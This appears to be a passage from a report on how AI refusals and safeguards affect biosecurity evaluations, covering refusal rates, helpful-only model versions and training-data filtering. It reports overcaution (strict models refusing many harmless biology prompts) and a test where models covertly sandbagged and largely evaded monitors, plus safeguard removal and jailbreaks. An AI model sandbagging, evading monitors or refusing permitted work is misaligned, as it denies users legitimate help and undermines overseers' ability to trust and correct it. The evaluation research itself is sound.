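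*JudgeSense* (2026) studied models that grade other models' output and found that one declined a quarter of the items in one task while another declined none. Rewording the instructions could also change whether a grader answered at all. The paper therefore reports worst-case bounds beside the score for answered items, and notes that the bounds are wide where refusals are common. Models also grade many biology tests, and a grader that declines to read a hazardous answer adds to the missing scores caused by the tested model's own refusals.

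Testers can often narrow the range. On a four-option test, guessing on the refused questions would earn about a quarter of their marks, so a more realistic lower end in the example is 54.3% instead of 45.5%. Repeated runs also help. Liu and colleagues found that some models refused a task on certain runs and completed it on others, and the completed runs are evidence of what the refused ones would have produced. Evaluators can also test a helpful-only model, which removes most refusals but has its own problems.

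### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off its provider filter for biology, so any refusals came from the model. SecureBio ran the later version on four tests of knowledge:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5 score | GPT-5.5 refusals | Models that scored higher on what they answered |
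|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, mainly troubleshooting experiments (322 questions, some with images) | 52.0% | none | none |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | none | Claude Opus 4 (refused over half) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work on human pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4 (refused over 90%), GPT-5.4 (refused 35%) |
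| World Class Bio | Rare specialist knowledge (96 open questions) | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 (each refused about 16%) |

GPT-5.5 also scored higher than all the human experts on each test, though most experts answered only a subset of the questions.

The pathogen test shows how little a refusal-corrected score can mean. Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but it answered fewer than one in ten. Its range is more than 90 points wide, and its high accuracy may come from answering only the mildest questions. GPT-5.4 refused 35%, as in the worked example, so its range is 35 points wide. Unless GPT-5.4 got almost every question it answered right, that range includes GPT-5.5's 64.7%, and the results don't settle which model knows more about these pathogens. A better comparison would score GPT-5.5 on only the questions the other model answered, to show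 whether that model was ahead or had an easier set.

Even a 16% refusal rate matters. The next table applies the formulas to SecureBio's figures for World Class Bio, assuming the published scores measure accuracy on answered questions only.

| Model | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as wrong | Upper end of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 63.2% | 53.1% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.2% | 48.0% | 64.0% |
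| GPT-5.2 | 56.2% | 47.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.2% | 50.6% | 55.5% |

GPT-5.5 ranks last of the four models if refusals are left out and second if they count as wrong. All four ranges overlap, so any order is possible. The ends of the ranges are unlikely, since a model would have to get all or none of the refused questions right. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 are only four points apart, and fairly modest differences in q, the share of refused questions a model would have answered correctly, would close that gap.

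SecureBio also gave GPT-5.5 tasks to carry out with software tools, including the three in *ABC-Bench*. GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three but didn't set a record on any. It wholly or partly refused in 23% of its attempts at the most sensitive task, but in those attempts it still typically submitted a partly correct answer.

The other set, ABLE, has nine tasks that follow a dual-use protein-design project from planning to choosing the best candidates. An agent has to find and prepare a protein structure, select design software, run it and check the results. GPT-5.5 refused often on most of these tasks. When refusals were excluded, it performed about as well as other leading models, but SecureBio cautions that too few attempts remained to support firm conclusions.

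Some refused attempts earned points on several ABLE tasks, where GPT-5.5's accuracy over all attempts was higher than the share of attempts it didn't refuse. The model often said it could not help, proposed a safer alternative, and then did work on the alternative that met many of the original task's criteria. When the task was to choose a design tool, the model named several correct answers in one refusal while declining to recommend any. Every attempt at the planning task contained a refusal statement, and some still scored points.

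Neither of the usual scores works well when a refusal contains a partial solution. SecureBio's refusal-corrected accuracy excludes every attempt with a refusal statement, including those that succeeded. This leaves nothing to score on the planning task, although the model had shown some ability. Giving those attempts zero would be worse, because it would replace marks the model had earned with an assumption. For these attempts, the lower end of the range should be the score the model's output received.

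Three SecureBio biologists also spent about 22 hours in conversation with the two versions. They found that the models redirected sensitive requests towards concepts and withheld practical detail, as safe-completion training rewards. The redirected answers sometimes still contained dual-use information, and some refusals weakened when the experts reworded a request. For two of the three, refusals in their own specialities made it hard to tell how much the models knew, so expert questioning does not easily solve the problem. SecureBio did not systematically test whether the refusals would withstand jailbreaks. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern.

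### Which requests models refuse

*BioTIER*, which SecureBio also developed, measures refusals without scoring the quality of answers. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts. Of these, 249 concern catastrophic harm, and any general-access model should refuse them. Another 149 cover research that could be misused, and *BioTIER* would have models answer these only for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, and models should answer them. SecureBio gave each prompt to 52 models ten times.

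Models refused from 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the 398 sensitive prompts. Among Anthropic's other models, Claude Opus 4.8 refused about 95%, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. *BioTIER* attributes these differences to Anthropic reserving its strongest protections for its most capable models. The highest rate for an open-weight model was 47.1%, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Developers have begun to use the benchmark themselves. Reflection AI reports that its Beam model refused 62.9% of the catastrophic-harm prompts and 67.3% of the misusable-research prompts, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones.

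Models also differ in which prompts they refuse. Only 10 of the 398 sensitive prompts drew a refusal from every model in at least seven of ten attempts. Most models answered every prompt in one group, whose topic *BioTIER* keeps anonymous, and that group accounted for over 40% of the prompts that the four strictest models answered when they should have refused. Anthropic's models refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones more often than other developers' models did. So if refusals are left out of the scores, two developers' models are scored on different questions even when their refusal rates are equal.

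Refusal rates can also change over time for the same named model. SecureBio first ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.8 in the spring and repeated the test on 2 July 2026. Gemini's refusal rate on the sensitive prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5's fell by 15 points, Grok's fell by 12, and Opus 4.8's held steady. In July, almost all of Gemini's refusals came from a provider-level block, which had caused none in the spring. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes these shifts as evidence that companies adjust their safeguards after release. Suppose a capability test met the same refusal rates as the sensitive prompts, and Gemini got 70% of the questions it answered right both times. If refusals counted as wrong, its score would have dropped by almost 20 points within weeks, with no loss of knowledge.

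Refusal rates also depend on the prompt's wording. Weidener and colleagues tested four alternative versions of the general instructions on five models. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, and those of the other three by between 26.7 and 86.7. A refusal rate therefore applies only to a particular model, date and prompt, and a tester who uses another study's rate for r may be far off.

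*BioSecBench-Refusal* tests whether the refusals fall on the right requests. Wintermute and colleagues combined 61 routine tasks adapted from published research with 46 fictional "red-team" tasks. Each red-team task hides a hazard that the agent can recognise only by analysing the attached data, for example by working out that an unlabelled protein sequence is a toxin. They ran sixteen systems three times on every task. The systems refused between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks, and nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks.

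The two refusal rates rose and fell together across the sixteen systems (a correlation of 0.91), which Wintermute and colleagues interpret as a sign that wording triggers most refusals. One routine task asks for molecules that bind a snake toxin, as antivenom researchers might, and the word "toxin" alone looks suspicious. The hazards in the red-team tasks are in data files, which a filter reading the request doesn't analyse. The study's design probably widens the gap between the two rates, because the researchers wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the published studies they chose often contained them. The strict models refuse nearly all of *BioTIER*'s sensitive prompts, which ask for dangerous information directly, so the gap doesn't show that models refuse harmless requests more than openly dangerous ones.

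Models identified slightly more of the hazardous tasks when Wintermute and colleagues asked them only to judge whether each task should go ahead. GPT-5.5 and Grok identified between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks as hazardous, compared with 13% when they were asked to do the work. But provider filters blocked so many of the requests that few of the models' own decisions were left to count.

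### When refusals lower the benign proxy

How much refusals lower the benign proxy depends on which harmless tasks it includes. Most models would lose almost nothing on ordinary biology, since the majority of the 52 models answered more than 98% of *BioTIER*'s harmless prompts. Some of the strictest models answered fewer, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76.3%), Claude Opus 4.7 (78.7%) and several other Claude models (86.3% to 89.4%). Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 mostly refused prompts in the themes that *BioTIER* calls "close-to-boundary", such as textbook-level virus biology or the history of arms control, and refused few in general biology.

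Refusals cause larger losses on laboratory tests. Opus 4 refused more than half of SecureBio's molecular biology test, which covers the standard methods an assessor would naturally choose as a proxy for weapons-relevant capability. In *ABC-Bench*, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each refused more than half of their attempts at designing DNA fragments for a widely used assembly method. Liu and colleagues leave refusals out and flag such results as low-confidence. Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 on its remaining attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4, which refused nothing, scored 0.96. Counting refusals as wrong would put Opus 4.6 below 0.50, well behind the older model on a task at which it may be just as good.

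The error then carries over into the estimate of hazardous skill. In the five invented models from the previous section, latent hazardous skill was 10 plus 0.8 times general skill. Suppose a new model would score 80 on the general test if it answered everything, but it refuses a quarter of the questions, and the refused questions are as hard as the rest. If refusals count as wrong, its proxy score is 60, and the line predicts a hazardous score of 58, although its latent hazardous skill is 74.

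Testing the model on hazardous questions may not reveal the mistake. If it refused about 22% of those, again regardless of difficulty, its hazardous score would also be 58. The model would then fall exactly on the line and look like a weaker model with no safeguards.

A proxy far from anything sensitive, such as mathematics or plant genetics, avoids most refusals but is also further from the skill the assessor wants to estimate. Practical virology is much closer, but it is also where strict models are most likely to refuse harmless questions. An assessor who uses the closer proxy needs to report the refusal rate and range for both the proxy and the hazardous test. Someone also has to read a sample of the answers, because partial answers can lower the proxy score without raising its refusal rate.

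## What can a model do once its refusals are removed?

When a model refuses part of a test, testers can only put bounds on the score it would have earned by answering every question. Running the test again on a helpful-only version replaces those bounds with a score. In published results, the score rose from zero to above the level of human experts on one test and hardly moved on several others. The size of the change depends largely on how many questions the model had been refusing.

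### How developers make and use a helpful-only version

A developer can make a helpful-only version of a model by leaving out the refusal training, or by training the finished model further and rewarding it for complying. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used the second method on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, while its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed about the same.

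Developers make helpful-only versions of their models because a release decision must still be sound if a user finds a jailbreak or an intruder steals the weights. This goes further than switching off the provider filter, since GPT-5.5 still refused some of SecureBio's tasks with that filter off.

Few outsiders get to test a helpful-only version because it is dangerous in itself. The extra training may damage the model's skills, as McCaslin and colleagues suspected.

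Developers publish their results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) counted the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most detailed of spring 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic handle refusals quite differently in their more recent cards, which makes their scores hard to compare.

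### How OpenAI adjusts Astra's scores for refusals

OpenAI sorts biological and chemical capability into two levels. A High model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, while a Critical model can help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one, or do the whole job without human intervention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places Astra at High, based partly on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. It reports two scores for each test, one counting refusals as wrong and the other counting them as right.

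| Test | Questions | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

These are the two ends of the range of possible results on any test with refusals. On the tacit-knowledge test, they fall on opposite sides of OpenAI's threshold, so the verdict depends on how refusals are treated. On three other tests, both ends fall on the same side.

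That test has 60 four-option questions about things people usually learn only by doing the work. Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial answers. The threshold was 48 correct answers (80%), so Astra needed ten more from those 16 questions. Guessing would have added about four, for a total of 70%. If it had done as well on them as on the 44 it answered, it would have got about 14 right and finished at 86%. Running a helpful-only version on those 16 questions would show whether it reaches the threshold.

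OpenAI counts refusals as right to get a cautious upper bound on a model's capability, but this can distort comparisons between successive models. Suppose a model would get 70% of a test right, and its successor knows as much but refuses 30% of the questions, regardless of difficulty. The successor would score 49% if refusals count as wrong, which looks like a sharp decline, and 79% if they count as right, which looks like a clear improvement.

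OpenAI reports that Astra refused notably more on some of these tests than earlier models, and it attributes most of the large jump in some scores to safety training. OpenAI is also considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because recent models may be close to the highest scores those tests can measure.

### Astra without its refusals

For the Critical level, OpenAI reports scores from a helpful-only version of Astra, on the grounds that it trained the standard model to refuse many of the relevant requests. The table shows the tests for which OpenAI gives scores for both versions.

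| Test | Standard Astra | Helpful-only Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of mutations on a human protein (share of variation explained) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into animal cells (composite score) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (prediction error, lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Picking the protein that binds (share correct, now retired) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30% |

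Removing the refusals raised scores on two tests, lowered them on one and made no difference on the last. None of the changes was nearly large enough to close the gap to a threshold. One explanation is that Astra refused little of this material, so there was little to recover. Another is that the helpful-only training reduced the model's skill somewhat and hid a modest gain, but the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

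The first explanation seems more likely to me from the nature of the tests, which are all benign proxies.

The human protein is not a threat, the evolving viruses cannot infect people, and the coronavirus experiments used particles that could not reproduce. A model has little reason to refuse these tasks, so a helpful-only version adds little. It would add much more on the tacit-knowledge test, where OpenAI relied on arithmetic.

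Removing refusals also doesn't repair a flawed test. OpenAI retired the protein-binding test partly because some interim versions of its models had inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that each set contained exactly one correct answer.

SecureBio tested Astra before release, with the provider's classifiers off. Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. On World Class Bio it scored 61.6%, below the 67.6% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores come from the standard version and exclude refusals, so they have the same weaknesses as any refusal-corrected score.

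In SecureBio's longer tasks, the helpful-only version of Astra reproduced biological AI models from published papers and reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of evading the checks companies run on DNA orders, the helpful-only versions of the two models scored almost the same (0.728 and 0.726). One of Astra's answers was the first to earn full marks, though SecureBio's experts were unsure that it would work in practice.

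### Fable and Mythos: one model with two sets of safeguards

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, so comparing them comes close to a controlled experiment. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards, and only a small number of vetted partners can use it.

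Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 in areas where Fable 5's classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, in areas where they do. In cybersecurity, this is because the system sends the request to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would therefore get the same score on a benign proxy such as mathematics, and an assessor would predict the same hazardous skill for both. That prediction would be right about their latent capability, which is identical, but would overestimate Fable 5's deployed performance.

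Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test give a rough idea of the gap: Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.47. If Fable's classifiers flagged every question and passed it to Opus 4.8, users would lose about nine points. They might lose more, because Opus 4.8 refuses most sensitive biology prompts and Anthropic blocks some harmful biology requests outright. They would lose less if the classifiers missed some of the questions.

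A handover from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 is harder to spot than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. A count of refusals would miss it, and a refusal-corrected score for Fable 5 would then partly measure Opus 4.8 unless the tester recorded which model replied.

Anthropic kept the arrangement for its next release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the version that reflects the model's underlying capabilities, but Mythos 5.1 is not a helpful-only model. It refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and Anthropic keeps a separate helpful-only version for some tests. Outside evaluators may get a version with the training that discourages harmful answers, a version without it, or both. A score reported for Mythos may therefore understate what the model can do.

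Anthropic judges the risk of the model without Fable's extra protection. It treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It placed the model below its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same overall conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The case for releasing Fable to the public therefore depends on how well its classifiers work.

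### Reporting only the highest score

Anthropic ran its automated biology tests for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on several training snapshots and a helpful-only version. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's ceiling. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, though the best of several noisy scores will tend to be a little too high. This method also hides how much the safeguards lowered the scores, because readers don't know which version produced each one.

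Opus 5 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where human experts average 22.1%. Astra scored 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong, 57.8% in SecureBio's run with refusals left out, and 63.1% with refusals counted as right. Opus 5 is ahead of Astra on the first two measures and behind on the third.

Opus 5 also scores higher than Mythos 5 on the test (0.59 against 0.56), but Anthropic considers Mythos 5 the stronger model in biology. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and an early snapshot of Opus 5 to plan and run a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. The Opus 5 snapshot delivered 17 in one attempt and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are very few, but they suggest that a short test can miss weaknesses that matter in a long project, even with every safeguard off.

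Chemistry gets much less attention than biology. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical-weapons testing with human experts for Opus 5. OpenAI concentrates on biology because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the biology results to judge the combined biological and chemical category. An estimate of Astra's skill in weapons-relevant chemistry therefore relies on its biology results as a further proxy.

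### Deliberate underperformance

A helpful-only version of a model doesn't refuse, but it could still answer badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Its score would then be too low, and counting refusals wouldn't reveal the problem.

OpenAI tested whether it could detect sandbagging on 400 WMDP questions. When researchers told Astra to underperform, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol also underperformed. A monitoring program then read the models' written reasoning. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. A second monitor, part of the system OpenAI uses in its products, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra covertly underperforming.

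Both models did this because researchers told them to, so the experiment shows that they can do it, not that they tend to. Anthropic reports that it found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is reassuring only if its monitors would have detected sandbagging, and OpenAI's result is a reason to be cautious about assuming they would.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

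Wallace and colleagues point out that developers usually estimated the risk of releasing an open-weight model from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, even though anyone who downloads the model can change that behaviour. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, the team tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it.

The study assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget that could run to millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first removed the model's refusals, then trained it further to make it better at biology and at using a web browser. Because the further training added some new skill, the result measures more than the model's latent capability.

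They compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which they did not train further. They also compared it with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the High level.

Scores changed most on a test of long written answers about planning biological attacks. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, and the modified version scored above the human experts. The other three in-house tests were mostly benign proxies that drew few refusals. The model still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. Taking its most common answer over many attempts at the same question did not help either.

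| Compared with | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only o3, in-house tests | One point better on tacit knowledge, worse on the rest |
| Kimi K2 | About equal on tacit knowledge |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Slightly better on published protocols |
| All three open-weight models | About equal on long written answers, better on TroubleshootingBench |
| o3 and DeepSeek R1-0528, SecureBio's four tests | Similar to o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing |

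Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available in open-weight models but would not substantially advance it. The finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI acknowledges that it underestimated the other open-weight models by not training them in the same way as gpt-oss. This makes the conclusion safer, because gpt-oss would have stood out even less if they had been. A more serious problem is that the argument only compares a new model with those already released. If each new open-weight model may be slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases can add up to a large increase without any one of them looking significant. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, and the 2025 comparison is weak evidence about the open-weight models available now.

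### RAND on newer open-weight models

More recent work suggests that the gap between open-weight and closed models is now small. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research organisation, said in a RAND interview that her team had tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. She called removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost" and thinks many capable actors could do it.

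The attacker in OpenAI's study had a budget in the millions because the aim was to add skill as well as remove refusals. Guerra's account concerns only removing refusals, which may be all an attacker needs if the model already has the relevant knowledge. She adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, since the attacker would still have to obtain materials and make, test and release the agent.

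Few developers evaluate their open-weight models with refusal removal in mind. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that current practice suits closed models and overlooks risks specific to open ones. They reviewed 37 open-weight model families released between 2025 and April 2026 against four criteria of their own. One family met all four, and most met none. A published score for an open-weight model may therefore describe only the version the developer released, while an attacker has more reason to use a modified one.

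### Does getting past a refusal restore full accuracy?

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* multiplies compliance rate by accuracy. Using this formula to predict what a jailbreak would yield assumes that the jailbroken model's answers are as accurate as those of an unrestricted model. Some evidence supports this assumption when further training removes the refusals. gpt-oss's GPQA score held up, and Astra's scores moved only slightly in either direction.

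A jailbroken model may be less accurate than a helpful-only one, because the altered prompt can distract it or lead it to a vaguer answer. Wallace and colleagues used helpful-only o3 to estimate the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3. That is reasonable for a worst case, but they didn't measure how far a real jailbreak would fall below that estimate.

A jailbroken model could score far below a helpful-only one. Suppose a helpful-only model gets 80% of a set of questions right. A jailbreak gets answers to 90% of them, but only 60% of those answers are correct. The attacker then gets correct answers to 54% of the questions, 26 points below the helpful-only score. Trying again may raise the 90%, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate, and someone without training in biology may not be able to tell which ones are wrong.

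Two comparisons would measure the loss. A tester could compare the accuracy of the jailbroken model and the helpful-only version on the same hazardous questions. The tester could also apply the jailbreak to harmless questions that the model already answers, so that any drop in score must come from the jailbreak. In either case, the tester needs to check answers against a key or have experts grade them, because a judge model can grade too leniently, as the one in *FUSE* did, and count fluent but wrong answers as jailbreak successes.

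Without such measurements, a helpful-only score is best treated as an approximate upper bound on what a jailbreak can get from the same version of a model. The bound is approximate because helpful-only training can itself lower the score.

### Safeguards as an obstacle to novices

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied what people without biological expertise could do with models that still had their safeguards, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice questions for two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI models. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer coding tasks either with or without the models. Everyone could search the internet, and the most demanding tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

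The participants with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Safeguards did little to stop the participants, 89.6% of whom reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information. One likely reason is that they had several companies' models to choose from, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude models, so if one model refused, they could try another. Claude Opus 4, one of the stricter models, became available halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. Accuracy on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, most of which Opus 4 refuses to answer, was about four times as high with AI models as without.

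The 89.6% figure is self-reported and covers models from mid-2025, and some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts. The strictest models now refuse nearly all of *BioTIER*'s sensitive prompts, but others refuse very few, so a novice who can choose any model may be no worse off. The participants worked entirely on computers, so the study doesn't show whether the help would carry over to a laboratory.

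The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Novices don't always know what to ask or which answer to trust, so a model's latent capability can overstate what they get from it, even when the safeguards barely interfere.

### What a helpful-only test cannot show

Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge that data filtering kept out, or restore knowledge that unlearning removed or suppressed.

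Suppose a developer filters a hazardous subject out of the training data so thoroughly that the model can only guess at four-option questions about it. The standard and helpful-only versions both score about 25%, so refusals aren't hiding any knowledge. The same two scores could come from a model whose developer used unlearning to suppress the knowledge, leaving much of it in the weights. An assessor could reasonably but wrongly judge that second model harmless in the subject.

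The difference matters little to someone who can use the model only through a company's website, since neither version will give a useful answer, but it matters a great deal for an open-weight model, whose users can train it on the missing subject. The helpful-only score doesn't measure how much computing, data and skill that training would take.

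## What does a model lose when hazardous data is left out of its training?

Experiments suggest that data filtering opens a wider gap between benign and hazardous skill in larger models. They also suggest that a small amount of further training closes this gap, although the models tested were far smaller than today's leading commercial ones.

### How filtering works

To filter training data, the developer builds a classifier that scores each piece of text for how likely it is to belong to the forget domain, usually by training a small model on examples that experts or larger models have labelled. The developer then removes everything that scores above a chosen threshold and trains the main model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold catches more hazardous text but also removes more ordinary biology.

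To measure the filter's effect, researchers train a second model of the same size, for the same amount of training, on the unfiltered data. They then test both models on the forget and retain domains. Each comparison takes two full training runs, so researchers mostly use small models.

Most filters judge whole documents. Suppose a 2,000-word review article contains 40 words of hazardous detail (invented figures). A document filter must either delete the 1,960 harmless words too or keep all 2,000. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a filter that labels each *token*, a word or word fragment that the model reads as one unit. They tested two ways to handle the flagged tokens. With *loss masking*, the model still reads them as context for the words that follow, but training doesn't adjust the weights to predict them. *Removal* also replaces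 them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about the flagged words by reading them.

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering on models with 521 million parameters, removing 3% to 50% of the training text. Token filtering did less damage to skill in neighbouring subjects than document filtering did for the same loss of skill in the targeted domain.

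### Anthropic's filter: a small loss in a model that knew little

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six kinds of classifier on synthetic documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what counts as harmful, was the most accurate, but running it over a whole training corpus would have cost too much. They therefore chose a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned for the job and that did almost as well.

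Chen and colleagues also tried using the two classifiers in sequence. The resulting model did slightly better on hazardous questions than an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they used to test the classifiers. A developer who reports only a classifier's accuracy has therefore not shown that the filter works.

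With the fine-tuned classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so Chen and colleagues count only the part above it:

share of skill kept = (filtered accuracy − 25) / (unfiltered accuracy − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter removed about a third of the measurable hazardous knowledge. It caused no significant drop on any harmless test, including the ordinary chemistry and biology questions that the researchers thought an overly aggressive filter was most likely to affect.

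An assessor using those chemistry and biology questions as a benign proxy would expect the filtered and unfiltered models to get the same hazardous score, and would be wrong by only 2.9 points. The error is small because the unfiltered model had very little hazardous knowledge to begin with. GPT-6 Astra got about 85% on a sample of WMDP questions, and a model at that level would lose 20 points if filtering removed a third of its score above guessing. This experiment doesn't show whether the same filter would remove the same share from a much stronger model. Chen and colleagues didn't try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning and left that to future work.

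### *Deep Ignorance*: resistance to fine-tuning, but not to a passage in the prompt

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested restoration in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each.

The filter has two stages. The first searches every document for terms from a blocklist drawn from 24,453 papers on dual-use biology. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look. A classifier then selects which of the rest to drop. The whole procedure took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every document that the blocklist flags, about 8.4% of the corpus. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on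 the same number of tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, compared with 25% for blind guessing. A model with no hazardous knowledge can therefore score far above chance, which makes a filter look weaker than it is. To correct for this, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version of the test from 1,076 WMDP questions, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

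The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the separately rated answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of hazardous text. Filtering had little effect on general knowledge, commonsense reasoning or reading comprehension.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the same 24,453 papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The models withstood this better than any of the alternatives, which earlier attacks had undone within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues report the 10,000 steps as the length of the attack that their models resisted. Later work sometimes cites the figure as the amount of training needed to recover the lost skill, but full recovery may take more training than that. Fine-tuning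 on encyclopedia articles, which stood in for harmless customisation, didn't bring the knowledge back at all, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read and reason. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

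Filtering affects which benign proxy an assessor should trust. A test of general reasoning overstates what a filtered model can recall about the hazardous domain, but it may be about right for the same model with a search tool and the relevant papers. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone with a search tool could read the papers directly, so the model adds less. That is fair for simple lookups, but less convincing for users who can't understand the papers they find.

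### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have almost no dangerous ability to measure, so the researchers used medicine as a substitute for the hazardous domain and biology as the closest subject that the models were meant to keep.

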